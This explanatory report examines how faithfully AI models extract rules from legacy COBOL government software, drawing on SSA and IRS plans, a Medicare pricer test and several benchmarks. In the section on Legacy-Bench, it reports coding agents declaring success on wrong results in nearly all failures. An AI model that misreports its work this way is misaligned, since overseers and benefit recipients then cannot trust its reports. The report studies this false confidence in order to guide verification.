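# Checking Whether Rules an AI Extracts from Legacy Government Software Are Faithful

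## What is an AI extracting from old government software, and what would make the result faithful?

Many governments work out pensions, taxes and health claims on legacy systems, which are old programs still in daily use. The code is often in COBOL, a business programming language from the late 1950s, or in assembly language, which spells out a processor's instructions one at a time. In 2016 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of the US Congress, reported that the Social Security Administration used 162 COBOL subsystems to determine who was eligible for retirement benefits and for how much. By February 2025, agencies had finished modernizing only three of the ten federal systems that the GAO identified in 2019 as most in need of it. According to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Identifies 11 Most Critical Legacy Tech in Need of Modernization*, eight of the 11 systems on the GAO's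 newer list use outdated languages, and the Treasury's systems on the list run on COBOL and assembly.

Agencies and software companies now want to speed this up with large language models, which are AI systems that learn from large amounts of text and code. In rule extraction, a model reads the old code and writes out the rules the code applies, in prose, tables or a formal notation. In re-implementation, programmers build a new system from these rules. A rule here is a condition and its consequence for a case, such as who qualifies or how a payment is computed. Once the new system is running, people's pensions depend on whether the written rules match those the old program applied. Agencies usually extract the rules because nobody has a reliable copy of them, so the match is hard to establish.

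### What the old code looks like

A COBOL program keeps its data definitions apart from its instructions. The definitions fix each field digit by digit: how long it is, where the decimal point sits, whether it can hold a minus sign. Programs share them through copybooks, files that the compiler copies into every program that names them, so that one edit can change the behaviour of hundreds of programs. The instructions sit in paragraphs, which are labelled blocks. The computer runs them from top to bottom unless a statement sends it somewhere else. An invented fragment of a benefits program shows how rules live in such code:

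```
2000-BASE-AMOUNT.
    MOVE RATE-AMT (YEAR-IDX) TO BENEFIT.
    IF BENEFIT > 800 MOVE 800 TO BENEFIT.
    IF CLAIM-TYPE = "S" GO TO 2200-ISSUE-PAYMENT.
2100-OTHER-PENSION.
    SUBTRACT OTHER-PENSION FROM BENEFIT.
2200-ISSUE-PAYMENT.
    MOVE BENEFIT TO PAYMENT-AMT.
```

The program looks up a base amount for the claim's year, caps it at 800, and subtracts any other pension the claimant receives. For survivors' claims (type S), a GO TO skips the subtraction. No line states that survivors keep their full benefit, so a reader who overlooks the GO TO will miss the rule.

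Some of the program's behavior also depends on the copybook and can't be learned from the COBOL paragraphs alone. Suppose the copybook defines BENEFIT as a four-digit number with no sign, and the program subtracts a claimant's other pension of 450 from a base amount of 300. The claimant should presumably get nothing, but COBOL drops the minus sign when it stores −150 in an unsigned field, so the payment comes out at 150.

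The amounts usually sit in rate tables with a row for each year. Agencies still recompute old claims, so the old rows have to stay, along with the special conditions that lawmakers attached to particular years. Most of the work happens in overnight batches. A control script runs programs one after another on whole files of claims, and each program's output file becomes the next one's input. A single rule can therefore span several programs, as when one job sets a flag on a record and another, hours later, reads the flag and reduces the payment.

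SSA had more than 60 million lines of COBOL in 2016, and millions more in other old languages, Kelly reported in *DOGE Plans to Rebuild SSA Codebase in Months* (WIRED, March 2025). That code issues Social Security numbers, manages payments and calculates what beneficiaries receive. A former senior technologist at the agency told Kelly that even minor changes could cause failures across programs.

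### Why the code is often the only full record

A statute that sets out an entitlement rarely specifies everything a computer needs to apply it. Somebody had to decide where to round, which deduction comes first, what to do when a date of birth is missing, and how to treat a claim that falls under two years' rules. Programmers made many of these decisions themselves or coded what a policy office told them by memo or telephone, and the code stayed in use after the memos were lost.

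In a letter to SSA's commissioner, Senators Warren and Wyden (2025) drew on testimony from the agency's inspector general to explain that its COBOL code turns complex laws and regulations into payments. Naik and Brunelle, researchers at MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, similarly write in *Legacy IT Modernization with AI* that agencies must carry over the decades of federal laws and regulations embedded in their old software.

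Documentation seldom supplies what is missing. Insurance Journal reported in 2025 that legacy systems often lack it, and that some companies have brought former employees out of retirement to maintain them. Several core systems at APIS IT, the public company that runs much of the Croatian government's computing, had little or no documentation and depended on what staff remembered, according to IBM's *Unravelling the past, rebuilding the future, with Bob* (2026), a vendor's case study of its own product.

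### Translating, extracting and starting from the law

Using AI on old government code involves at least three different jobs, though officials tend to talk about them as one. Success at one job is weak evidence of success at the others.

Translation turns each COBOL statement into its equivalent in a newer language such as Java. It also carries over the jumps and odd field definitions, perhaps in a different form, and it can be done without knowing what the rules are. SSA had this in mind in March 2024, when it asked companies for a generative AI tool capable of "transforming Legacy Code to modern languages", as quoted by Social Security News in *Social Security Ready To Start Moving To The Use Of Generative AI* (2024).

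Rule extraction aims to produce a statement that a benefits specialist could read and amend: survivors receive the year's rate up to 800, and other claimants receive the same amount minus any other pension. An unnamed technology executive at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, described this task in Nextgov's *IRS is evaluating its tech investments and modernization* (2025). The executive said the agency could now use generative AI "to extract that logic from the legacy code" and had changed its approach as a result.

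A programmer or a model can write code from the statute without using the old program, and a reviewer then judges the code against the statute. Where the new code and the old program disagree, the old program may have been wrong.

The missing minus sign shows how much these jobs differ. A careful translator can preserve the omission without noticing it. Someone extracting rules has to notice it and put it into words, and someone working from the statute would never see it. The GAO describes tools meant to help the IRS understand 60-year-old code and rewrite it in a modern language. That phrase covers both extraction and translation, and a reader cannot tell from such phrases which of the two an agency has tried.

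### From code to rules, step by step

The crudest way to extract rules is to paste a block of code into a chatbot and ask what it does. Insurance Journal found engineers doing this with ChatGPT and similar tools. This can work for one program, but extracting rules from a system of thousands of programs requires a pipeline. The stages are much the same across products.

First, an ordinary parser, with no AI in it, turns the text into a tree of statements and inserts the copybooks. It also records which paragraphs can jump to which, and which fields each statement reads or changes. This is static analysis, which examines a program's structure without running it. The parser must also cover the overnight control scripts, or the links between programs will be missing from all later steps.

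The next stage splits the code, since a model can process only a limited amount at once. Splitting at paragraph boundaries is easy but risky. In the fragment above, it would separate paragraph 2100 from the jump that exempts survivors, so the paragraph would appear to subtract the other pension from every claim. It is safer to follow the data and group together every statement that can affect one output, such as the payment amount, wherever those statements appear in the code.

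The model then describes each piece. Its output is usually an intermediate representation, a form between code and finished rules, such as structured prose or a table of conditions. Naik and Brunelle's team at MITRE generated and scored such representations. They report that language models can reliably produce them from legacy code at scale, but that the available performance measures did not match human experts' judgments of their quality. This mismatch makes the representations much less useful, because an agency can have descriptions of all its code and still lack an automatic score for deciding which ones to trust. Naik and Brunelle call performance on the combination of old languages and complex government systems unproven, and recommend close supervision for mission-critical work.

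In the next step, assembly, the model or a team of analysts merges the descriptions, replaces field names with what they stand for, removes duplicates, attaches the rate tables and puts the rules in order. For the fragment, a correct result has two entries. A survivor receives the year's rate or 800, whichever is less. Anyone else receives that same amount minus any other pension, with a negative result paid as if it were positive. The rule for negative results looks like a mistake, and an analyst tidying up the list would be tempted to delete it.

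Finally, programmers or another model rebuild the system from the assembled rules. They can introduce errors even if the list is perfect. By this stage they have usually stopped looking at the COBOL, so nothing alerts them if a rule is missing from the list.

### What faithful means

Extracted rules are faithful if they give the same result as the old program on every case it can receive. Write P for the old program, R for the extracted rules, and X for the set of admissible inputs. Then R is faithful to P when

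R(x) = P(x) for every x in X.

An input x includes everything the result depends on, such as the claim form, the claimant's stored record, the rate tables, the flags that earlier jobs have set and the date of the run. The result includes the payment, any updates to records and any letters the program triggers. X contains every case the program can receive, whether or not anyone has yet submitted it. Twenty yes-or-no facts about a claimant allow 1,048,576 combinations, even before counting dates and amounts. R is unfaithful if it differs from P on even one x in X.

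To see what the equation demands of the rules, treat each one as a step that changes the record of a case if its condition holds and otherwise leaves the record alone. The old program applies steps p₁, p₂, and so on up to pₙ, each to the result of the one before:

P(x) = pₙ(… p₂(p₁(x)) …).

The extracted rules r₁ to rₙ should do the same. They can fail to in several ways.

A rule can be incorrect, often because of a dropped condition, meaning that the rule is missing one of the tests that limit when it applies. For example, the old program pays 800 to a survivor with a base amount of 900 and another pension of 150. If the extracted rule for other pensions is missing its exception for survivors, R gives 650.

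An omission is a missing rule. Leaving out a step has the same effect as replacing it with one that does nothing. Without the 800 limit, a claimant with a base amount of 900 and no other pension receives 900 instead of the 800 the old program pays. If an eligibility rule is missing, the claimant may lose the whole benefit. A technologist at SSA told Kelly that one of the big risks in a rewrite was "not paying someone at all and not knowing about it".

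The rules can also be complete and individually correct but in the wrong order. Take a claimant who is not a survivor, again with a base amount of 900 and another pension of 150. The old program applies the limit first and then subtracts the other pension, which gives 650. If the subtraction comes first, the result is 750, which is below the limit, so the claimant gets 100 too much. Order also matters across programs when one job depends on a flag that another sets, so the order of the overnight batch jobs is part of the rules too.

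The equation compares results, not wording, so R can omit code that no admissible case can reach and still be faithful. The boundary of X therefore matters. If no year's rate has ever exceeded 800, the limit looks like dead code, and an analyst could drop it without changing any payment to date. But next year's table is also an admissible input, and if its rate is 820, omitting the limit will cost money.

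The share of rules a model gets right is therefore a poor guide to the harm it might do. If 99 out of 100 rules are correct, the faulty one may affect every claim or one in a million. Errors in even a small share of payments affect many people. Warren and Wyden calculated that a 0.1 percent error rate at SSA could interrupt benefits for almost 70,000 people.

Faithful rules can still be unlawful, because they reproduce the old code's faults. A faithful set of rules for the fragment must pay 150 to the claimant whose other pension exceeds the benefit, even though that result is absurd. Real systems also have known faults. The Social Security Administration told Congress in its *FY27 Good Accounting Obligation in Government Act Report* that it would carry out certain audit recommendations in its modernized systems and not in the old ones. A perfect copy of the old code would lack those fixes.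 Faithfulness gives an agency a known starting point from which it can change rules deliberately.

### Who is doing this in late 2026

SSA's plans have been far bigger than anything the agency has reported as done. Well before generative AI, the SSA inspector general's *SSA's Software Modernization and Use of COBOL* examined whether the agency had a strategic plan to convert its old programs. In 2017 SSA announced that it would replace its core systems over about five years, but in 2020 it turned to public-facing projects because of the pandemic. In March 2025, Kelly reported that the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting group, was assembling a team to move every SSA system off COBOL within months. Kelly's sources thought this schedule would probably require generative AI to translate the code. In April Insurance Journal, citing one unnamed person,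 reported a slower plan for an AI-assisted upgrade that would take three years and cost about $1 billion. SSA did not respond to requests for comment on it. By June Warren and Wyden were asking the commissioner whether staff were following a DOGE plan or the agency's own.

The Social Security Administration (SSA) has set out other priorities in 2026. Its *FY 2027 President's Budget*, from April, includes $1.9 billion for information technology. The priority investments it lists include a larger online account, a digital Social Security card and an appointment calendar, but not the conversion of COBOL. In July the agency was promoting its automatic processing of Medicare claims, more than 340,000 so far, according to GovCIO's *SSA Cuts Wait Times, Claims Backlog Through Tech Modernization*. In August it was still collecting outside ideas for an AI strategy through its *Request for Information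 (RFI)* (2026), which lists five areas for comment, from recruiting AI talent to governance. Legacy code is not one of them. An agency well into a billion-dollar conversion would probably have mentioned it in one of these places, so the rewrite in months most likely never happened. It is unclear whether the three-year project survives in some smaller form.

IRS leaders have been more explicit about wanting AI to convert old code, but hardly more explicit about results. In 2025 the agency paused its modernization work, said it would rely more on generative AI to turn legacy code into modern languages, and set a goal of finishing most of its modernization within two years. That September, GAO's *IRS Is Developing a New Modernization Framework* (2025) restated that a documented plan should include milestones, a description of the work, and details of what will happen to the legacy system. In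 April 2026, Government Executive's *IRS lacks transparent plans to leverage tech* reported that GAO was still waiting for details more than a year after the pause. The IRS had meanwhile lost 31 percent of its IT staff, and one employee said of the available AI that "they don't have the right tools for us yet". The IRS did put a new processing engine for individual tax accounts into production in 2025, but that effort had begun more than a decade earlier.

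Faulkender, a former official close to the IRS, argued in the Journal of Accountancy in January 2026 that working code does not need replacing, because AI can program in the old languages. Outsiders would struggle to tell whether the IRS favors this view or conversion. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the agency had 126 active uses of AI in June 2025 and left 65 of them out of public reporting, as too sensitive or as exempt research. It is clearly moving toward greater use of AI, though. Heckman (2026) reported in *Tax chief pushes 'AI-first IRS' to get more out of agency's workforce* that the head of the agency was promoting an "AI-first IRS" in October 2026.

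Finished projects are easier to find in Europe, though they are smaller and mostly reported by people with something to sell. An IT consultant, Kresimir Mudrovcic, told Insurance Journal that his team had used AI tools to modernize a European government agency's pension system faster, but he did not name the agency. In the Croatian case, APIS IT gave an early version of Bob, IBM's coding assistant, more than 36 overnight job scripts and an application in PL/I, another old mainframe language, all from the early 1990s. Bob traced how the jobs ran and what depended on what, and produced diagrams and technical documentation in Croatian. IBM says operators verified that the documentation was 100 percent accurate, but does not explain how they checked it or what they would have counted as an error.

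APIS IT also used Bob to rebuild a ten-year-old web service and an internal management tool, both on Microsoft's .NET platform, which is current technology. As evidence that the web service rebuild succeeded, IBM reports that the new code compiled without problems. That shows the code is valid, but it doesn't show whether it returns the same answers as before. For the mainframe programs, IBM reports only documentation, and no new system built from it.

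## What mistakes do AI models make when they extract rules, and how often?

Counting the mistakes in a set of extracted rules requires a correct set to compare it with, which agencies rarely have. *Ensemble Methodology for Reference-Free Confidence Estimation in LLM-based Code Summarization* (2026) states that common accuracy measures do not apply to old COBOL because it has no reference documentation. Comments in the code are a poor substitute. In *Enhancing COBOL Code Explanations*, Lei, Liu and colleagues (2025) searched 2,316 paragraphs from 14 open-source COBOL projects for comments that two reviewers would both accept as correct explanations, and found 243.

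Few people have published error rates for AI rule extraction, and many of those people work for companies that sell tools for it. The most detailed count of errors covers two programs whose source code the US government made public.

### A test on two Medicare programs

Medicare, the US health insurance program for older and some disabled people, calculates payments with programs called pricers. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, released the pricers' COBOL code until January 2022, when it finished converting them to Java. The pricer for hospice claims has 4,692 lines, and the one for hospital outpatient claims has 18,835.

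In early 2026 Anthropic published a blog post about using Claude Code, its programming agent, to understand COBOL. An agent is a model that can open files and run commands over many steps, choosing each step itself. A team at the software company Swimm then tried Claude Code with the Opus 4.6 model on both pricers. Swimm's chief technology officer, Rosenbaum, described the results in *Can Claude Code Really Understand COBOL Applications?* Swimm sells a competing product, and the article ends by recommending tools that parse the whole program and use AI only for the wording.

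The team first deleted the programs' comments, reasoning that real enterprise code comes without explanations. It ran the agent three times on each program, and no run had access to another's results. The prompt was about 800 words and described four passes for the agent to make through the code. Each run took about 70 tool calls (actions such as opening or searching a file).

The simplest measure was the share of a program's paragraphs that the output mentioned. On the hospice pricer, the three runs mentioned between 69 and 86 percent. On the outpatient pricer, which is four times as long, they mentioned 24 to 35 percent. Even these figures overstate how much was extracted, because the output can name a paragraph without including any of its rules. None of the three runs extracted any rules from a 70-line paragraph of the outpatient pricer that decides whether a claim gets paid, caps the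 patient's share and handles reversals of claims.

The number of rules also varied between runs. From the same outpatient code, one run produced 140 rules and another 226, which is 61 percent more. (Rosenbaum calls this a 42 percent spread, which does not match the counts.) The longest list had the most errors, including nine wrong dollar amounts.

The team audited 280 rules from the best run on the hospice pricer. Twenty had descriptions too vague to use, such as "Sum, move, zero", which leaves out what the program is summing. Seven were misattributed, for example to the wrong year, and eleven were missing a condition. If no rule had two of these faults, 38 of the 280 were faulty, or 14 percent. This rate is for the agent's best run on the easier program, and it doesn't count rules the agent failed to extract.

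These figures may not match what an agency would see. Deleting the comments made the task harder than it would be at an agency whose programmers had left some. The agent also had to navigate the code without the parser that a full extraction pipeline runs first. But both programs are public, so Opus 4.6 may have seen them in training, comments included, which could have made the task easier. Rosenbaum reports no results for Swimm's own product on the same code, so the test can't show that the product does better.

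Rosenbaum also argues that no prompt can close the gaps, because an agent that chooses what to read next cannot know what it has not read. That fairly describes an agent working unaided, but the argument applies less to a pipeline that gives the model every paragraph in turn. Swimm's team did not test such a pipeline.

### The hospice rule that lost a condition

One of the eleven dropped conditions comes from this part of the hospice pricer, shown here without its line numbers:

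```
IF BILL-REV2 = '0652'
   IF BILL-UNITS2 > 0
      IF BILL-UNITS2 < 32
         COMPUTE WRK-PAY-RATE2 ROUNDED =
            ((98.19 * BILL-BENE-WAGE-INDEX) + 44.72)
```

Code 0652 stands for continuous home care, which hospices bill in 15-minute units. Medicare's continuous-care rate requires at least 32 units, or eight hours. If a hospice bills fewer, the program pays a flat daily amount, adjusted by an index of local wages. The amount is $142.91 when the index is 1.

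The three IFs are nested, so the program reaches the formula only if all three conditions hold. In words, the rule is: for code 0652, if the units are greater than 0 and less than 32, pay the flat amount. Claude Code's version kept the upper limit and lost the lower one. (As the article quotes it, the extracted rule also tests a field called BILL-REV for the value 2, where the code tests BILL-REV2 for 0652. That may be a slip in the article.)

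For a claim line with code 0652 and a wage index of 1, the two versions compare as follows.

| Units billed | This formula in the old program | The extracted rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Does not run | Pays $142.91 |
| 1 to 31 | Pays $142.91 | Pays $142.91 |
| 32 or more | Does not run | Does not apply |

The two agree on every line with at least one unit. A reader of the extracted rule would have no reason to ask about zero, since "fewer than 32 units" in ordinary English suggests that there were some units.

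The article prints only the five lines above, which aren't enough to tell what the old program pays on a zero-unit line. If nothing further down sets an amount, WRK-PAY-RATE2 keeps its previous value. If that value is zero, the extracted rule overpays by $142.91 on every such line, which fits Rosenbaum's conclusion that a system built from the rule would overpay. But a later ELSE could assign some other amount. An earlier check could also reject zero-unit lines, and then the missing condition would not change any payment. An analyst would have to follow the field through the whole program to find out, and someone who has only the extracted rule would not know to do this.

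### Which errors look correct

The Medicare test has examples of most types of extraction error. The exception is mistaking dead code, which no case can reach, for live code. Rosenbaum warns that an agent may do this but gives no example, so its entry in this table is hypothetical.

| Kind of error | Example | What a reader of the rules sees |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | No rules from the outpatient pricer's main payment paragraph | Nothing |
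| Dropped condition | "Units greater than 0" is missing | A complete, sensible rule |
| Wrong constant | A limit of $1,300 where the code has $1,288 | An ordinary amount |
| Loop reduced to a single step | A search repeated for each claim line becomes "load the table" | A complete, simple rule |
| Wrong date of effect | A feature from fiscal 2019 dated to fiscal 2016 | An ordinary date |
| Dead code reported as live | A repealed deduction listed as current | A complete rule, perhaps one that staff remember |
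| Empty description | "Sum, move, zero" | An obvious gap |

An empty description is the only obvious fault. In the audited sample, 20 rules had one, and a reviewer would have sent them back. The other 18 faulty rules, about one in 16 of the whole sample, would have looked finished.

The wrong constants can be convincing. The article lists four of the nine. Two are the 2016 and 2017 limits on what a patient pays toward an outpatient procedure. The code has $1,288 for 2016 and $1,316 for 2017, but the extracted rules have $1,300 and $1,340. The other two are outlier thresholds, which help determine when a hospital's costs are far enough above the normal payment for Medicare to pay extra. The extracted threshold for 2015 was too high, at $2,900 instead of $2,775, so some hospitals would lose extra payments. The one for 2017 was too low, at $3,325 instead of $3,825, so a hospital with costs $3,500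 above the normal payment would pass a test it should fail.

All four are amounts that Medicare could easily have set, so even an expert in hospital payment would have to check the source code to catch them. The article does not explain how the model got these numbers wrong when the correct ones are in the code. A likely reason is that a language model generates its output piece by piece, based on what is probable. If it has not opened the right table, or opened it much earlier, it can produce a probable number instead of the real one.

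The loop that shrank to a single step comes from the outpatient pricer's handling of PTCA lines. PTCA usually stands for coronary angioplasty, a procedure that opens blocked heart arteries. For each such line on a claim, the program searches a table for the date of service, then updates the entry for that date or adds one if it is missing. A claim with two lines for March 3 and one for March 5 should produce two entries, with the March 3 entry updated once. The extracted rule is, in effect, to set a flag on the claim and load the table if the PTCA flag is set. It omits the search, the repetition and the distinction between new and existing dates. Rosenbaum expects a system built from it to fail on claims with PTCA lines on different dates. It might well work on a claim with a single line.

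Programmers who treat a wrong date as documentation will look in the wrong part of the code. If they build it into the new system as the day the rule takes effect, the system will mishandle every claim the agency recomputes from the years between the wrong date and the correct one.

Dead code is hard to recognize in COBOL because a paragraph can run without any statement naming it, either because execution continues from the paragraph above or because it is part of a range being run. A model that looks only for explicit calls will mistake some live paragraphs for dead code and leave out rules that still apply to people. If it instead describes everything in the file, it will include rules that programmers disabled years ago by removing a single jump.

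### What other tests of reading COBOL have found

Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the Medicare extraction test, either by an independent team or with a newer model. The closest study is *Robustness and Reasoning Fidelity of Large Language Models* (Maharaj, Menon and colleagues, 2026), which uses the same outpatient pricer for a different task. The researchers wrote questions about the code's data structures, data flow and calculations, and gave them to four models. The researchers work at IBM, which sells its own tools for old code, but the models they tested on the pricer came from other companies.

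The models answered 87.1 to 98.6 percent of multiple-choice questions correctly, but only 32.0 to 71.4 percent when they had to answer without the choices. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, for instance, fell from 98.4 to 62.3 percent on the shortest stretch of code and from 94.0 to 32.0 percent on the longest. Another model graded the open answers, so strict or mistaken grading may account for some of the drop. The models tested are also well behind those of late 2026.

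Still, the gap matters for extraction, because a model extracting rules isn't given four candidates to choose from. It is also a reason to be cautious about demonstrations in which a model confirms a rule that an analyst already knows, since the same model may fail to come up with the rule unprompted.

Models have this weakness partly because they have seen little COBOL. *CoSTAR* (2026) reports that COBOL makes up 0.0186 percent of the programming-language text in The Stack v3, a large collection of code, because companies and governments keep most of their COBOL confidential. Public COBOL also lacks human-written summaries, which might help a model learn to describe such code.

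In *LLM Vs Rule-Based*, Chiranjeevi and Chimalakonda (2025) set out to measure how complete extracted rules are. They built COBRAIN, a tool that gives a language model a few worked examples and then has it extract rules from COBOL programs. They report its precision, the share of extracted rules that are correct, and its recall, the share of the correct rules that it extracted. An invented rule lowers precision, and an omitted rule lowers recall.

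COBRAIN had a precision of 1.0 and a recall of 0.746, measured against the output of another tool, COBREX, which extracts rules by tracing the possible paths through a program. The recall means that COBRAIN found about three quarters of what COBREX listed. Rules that both tools missed don't affect the score, and if COBREX listed something that wasn't a rule, leaving it out would lower COBRAIN's recall.

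The two researchers also compared both tools with a set of rules that people had put together by hand. For this they report F1, which combines precision P and recall R into one number:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

Against the human answer key, COBRAIN had an F1 score of 0.73 and COBREX 0.59, so COBREX, the answer key in the first comparison, was the less accurate of the two. COBRAIN also did worse against the human key than against COBREX, where its precision of 1.0 and recall of 0.746 would give an F1 of 0.85. If its precision was still perfect against the human key, an F1 of 0.73 implies a recall of 0.57, meaning it missed more than four rules in ten. In a separate study with 28 people, over 80 percent found COBRAIN's rules easier to understand than COBREX's. An agency choosing by readability would pick COBRAIN, but it could not tell from the clarity of the rules that others were missing.

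Scores for general quality are even harder to turn into an error rate. Lei and colleagues used two models together to explain COBOL paragraphs, and a third model scored the explanations 6.01 out of 10 on average, compared with 5.57 for a simpler method. The score combines accuracy with brevity and usefulness, so a short, helpful explanation that omits a condition could still score quite well.

### Agents that finish the job and get it wrong

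The most systematic evidence on whether an agent notices its own mistakes with old code comes from programming tasks. In *Legacy-Bench*, Tchourakov, Singhal and Reyes (2026) described several hundred tasks in old languages, 46 percent of them in COBOL. An agent has to fix a bug, write a new function or translate a program into another language, and hidden tests then check the result. All three researchers work for Factory, which sells a coding agent called Droid.

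In April 2026 the best of 12 combinations of model and agent solved 42.5 percent of the tasks. Claude Code with Opus 4.6, the pairing in the Medicare test, solved 33.0 percent, according to Factory's documentation. The same leading models solved more than 70 percent on well-known tests with modern code. COBOL was the main obstacle, accounting for 31 of the 44 tasks that no model solved. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, solved 34.8 percent of the COBOL tasks. Opus 4.6 solved 18.1 percent, the lowest of the models compared, so Swimm had picked a model that was weak in COBOL even for its time.

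In 97 percent of the failures, the agent compiled the program, ran it, looked at the output and declared success. In one payroll task, an agent calculated a health deduction of $275 instead of $125, which made the totals that depended on it wrong, but the program still passed 24 of 29 tests. Agents did best at fixing bugs in Java, where a failing program usually stops and reports the line at fault. By contrast, a COBOL program with a wrong field definition will often run to the end and print a believable number.

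The most common failure was nearly correct code with one wrong calculation. Almost as often, the agent handled the common cases but left out the rare ones. These failures resemble the wrong constants and omissions in the Medicare test, though here the agents were writing programs, not rules. Someone extracting rules gets even less warning than these agents did, because a written rule does not run. Given the 97 percent figure, an agent's own report of success is almost useless for deciding which results to check.

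Factory ran each task only once, so the scores could be higher with repeated attempts. It also only approximated the mainframe environment, so they could be lower on real systems. Factory's own agent scored higher than competing agents that used the same models. These caveats have little effect on the finding about false confidence, since a company that sells agents has little reason to exaggerate that problem.

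AI models also do worse on larger programs. *RepoMod-Bench* (2026) tested agents on moving whole projects to another programming language and found average pass rates of 91.3 percent on projects under 10,000 lines and 15.3 percent on those above 50,000. Coverage was also lower for the larger of the two pricers. SSA's 60 million lines would be more than 3,000 times as long as the outpatient pricer.

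### What the newest migration scores say about extraction

By October 2026, models had become much better at working with COBOL. OpenAI's *Advancing coding in low‑resource programming languages* introduced two new tests, one of which has a model move COBOL applications to a modern language without changing what they do. A migration counts as a success only if it passes every hidden test, and these tests compare outputs byte for byte. GPT-6.1 Sol succeeded in 86.6 percent of cases with little reasoning and in 97.9 percent with more, as Miranda (2026) reports in *ChatGPT ya programa en COBOL*. In the other test, the model builds a database engine from scratch, and the success rate in COBOL rose from 10.9 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol to 72.1 percent with GPT-6 Astra.

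Scores from outside the company are lower and harder to interpret. Vals AI's *Code Migration* (2026) measures the share of hidden tests that migrated programs pass. On October 29, when Vals AI replaced version 1.0 with a version that had revised tests, Claude Sonnet 5.5 led with 69.83 percent, ahead of Gemini 4 Argon with 68.17 and GPT-6 Astra with 67.74. But only 10 of the 40 programs in version 1.0 are in COBOL, and the other 30 are in modern languages.

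Under the published weights, COBOL counts for a quarter of the overall score, so the COBOL score works out to four times the overall score minus three times the score on the modern languages. The COBOL score is about 70 percent for Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and the older GPT 5.5, whose overall score is only 45 percent. No model on the list scores noticeably above 70 percent on COBOL. Many models probably pass nearly all the tests on seven of the ten COBOL programs and almost none on the other three, either because those programs are hard or because the tests had faults.

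The COBOL part no longer separated strong models from average ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a smaller relative of the model in the Medicare test, scores about 69 percent. Models of that generation could thus rewrite most of these COBOL programs in Java, while Opus 4.6 missed about two thirds of the paragraphs in the outpatient pricer. The programs differ, so the comparison is rough, but it is a good reason not to treat a migration score as a score for extraction.

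A high migration score is evidence that a model followed a program's jumps and field definitions, because it could hardly reproduce the output byte for byte otherwise. For example, a migration that lost the "greater than 0" condition will fail if the hidden tests include a claim with zero units. Current models would therefore probably do better on the two pricers than Opus 4.6 did, and an agency should not take Swimm's percentages as a forecast for a project starting now.

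But a migration test does not measure whether a model loses a condition when it extracts a rule. A model can migrate the hospice branch by turning three nested COBOL conditions into three nested Java conditions. To extract the rule, it has to compress those conditions into a sentence. A migration can also fail for reasons unrelated to rules, such as a missing space at the end of a line.

Accuracy also depends on the direction of translation. COBOL-Coder, a model specially trained on COBOL, translated 83.9 percent of short exercises correctly from COBOL to Java but only 34.9 percent from Java to COBOL, where most general-purpose models scored close to zero (Dau, Tan and colleagues, 2026, *COBOL-Coder*). The comparisons used old models, but they suggest that writing COBOL is much harder for a model than reading it. A poor score on a test that requires writing COBOL is therefore weak evidence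 about how well a model extracts rules.

Scoring rule extraction requires checking the written rules against the old program. *LegacyCodeBench* (Nikita and Thiyagarajan, 2026) does this by running the original code. OpenAI and Vals check only the new program, so neither score covers the case where a model writes out the rules and programmers build the new program from them.

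## Can wrong rules be found without running the old program?

Testing rules by running the legacy system requires a spare mainframe or a good emulator, the overnight control scripts, and realistic claims, which usually contain private records. Checks that use only the code and the extracted rules need none of this, so an agency can start them as soon as extraction finishes. These checks are good at finding missing rules and wrong numbers, but much worse at finding rules that misstate the code's logic.

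### Matching every piece of code to a rule

The parser that prepares code for extraction can also list every paragraph, branch and constant in it. An analyst or a short script then tries to match each item to an extracted rule. An item without a rule is dead code, housekeeping such as opening a file, or a rule the AI missed, and somebody has to decide which. The parser makes the list without AI, so the list is the same every time, unlike the sets of rules from repeated runs in the Medicare test.

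This check would have caught the worst faults in that test. The outpatient pricer's main payment paragraph would have been on the list with no rule next to it. Matching in the other direction, from rules to code, would have caught the wrong constants, because a script looking for $1,300 in the lines the rule came from would have found $1,288. The script has to search only those lines, because a rule that gives the 2016 limit for 2017 would pass a search of the whole program, which contains both amounts.

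The result also depends on how finely the parser divides the code. The hospice rule that lost "units greater than 0" would pass a check by paragraph, since it clearly came from the right paragraph. A check by branch would catch the omission, because the code has three IFs and the rule has only two conditions.

Even the most detailed check can miss a misread meaning. The invented benefits program has three paragraphs, two IFs, and the constants 800 and "S". Suppose a model reads the GO TO backwards and writes that survivors receive the year's rate, capped at 800, minus any other pension, while everyone else receives the capped rate with nothing subtracted. These rules account for every item on the list, but a survivor with a base amount of 900 and another pension of 150 gets 650 instead of 800, and any other claimant with the same figures gets 800 instead of 650. Rules in the wrong order pass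 for the same reason. The missing minus sign comes from a field definition, so it isn't on the list. The parser could list field definitions too, but the list would be much longer.

The leftover branches are probably the weak point in practice. COBOL programs contain many branches that test for the end of a file or a failed read, and an analyst who has marked hundreds of them as housekeeping may mark a real rule the same way.

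The IT services company Infosys tries to keep the model from skipping code during extraction. Its instructions, which appear in *Ensemble Methodology for Reference-Free Confidence Estimation in LLM-based Code Summarization*, tell the model to copy every executable line, in order, next to the description that covers it. A script can then find skipped lines by comparing the copied lines with the original code. This comparison can't show whether a description is correct, or even whether it is about the line next to it.

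*Leveraging Generative AI for Extracting Business Requirements from Legacy COBOL and PL/I* (Kalohia, 2026) describes a tool that links rules to code, tested on 3.4 million lines from the financial industry, mostly COBOL. Kalohia developed the tool and was piloting it with a customer, which creates a commercial interest in good results. A parser first identifies calls, files and data flows in the code. An OpenAI model receives these findings and fills in a fixed form for each rule. Ordinary code then rejects any form that has empty fields or refers to a program, paragraph or data field the parser did not find. The tool then links each rule to the lines that support it, so a reviewer can look them up. In informal trials without the parser, the model invented more and covered less of the code.

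These checks catch a rule about a nonexistent field but miss one that cites a real paragraph and describes it wrongly. Kalohia acknowledges that "traceability alone cannot ensure correctness".

The paper's summary reports 93 percent agreement with rules that experts had written, but the evaluation describes this figure as precision. Two experts judged a sample of the tool's rules, with a third to settle disputes, and found 93 percent correct. This figure doesn't account for rules the tool failed to extract. Kalohia names recall as a measure and had 984 expert-written rules from 158 programs to compare with, but reports no recall figure. Missing rules come first on the list of the tool's failures.

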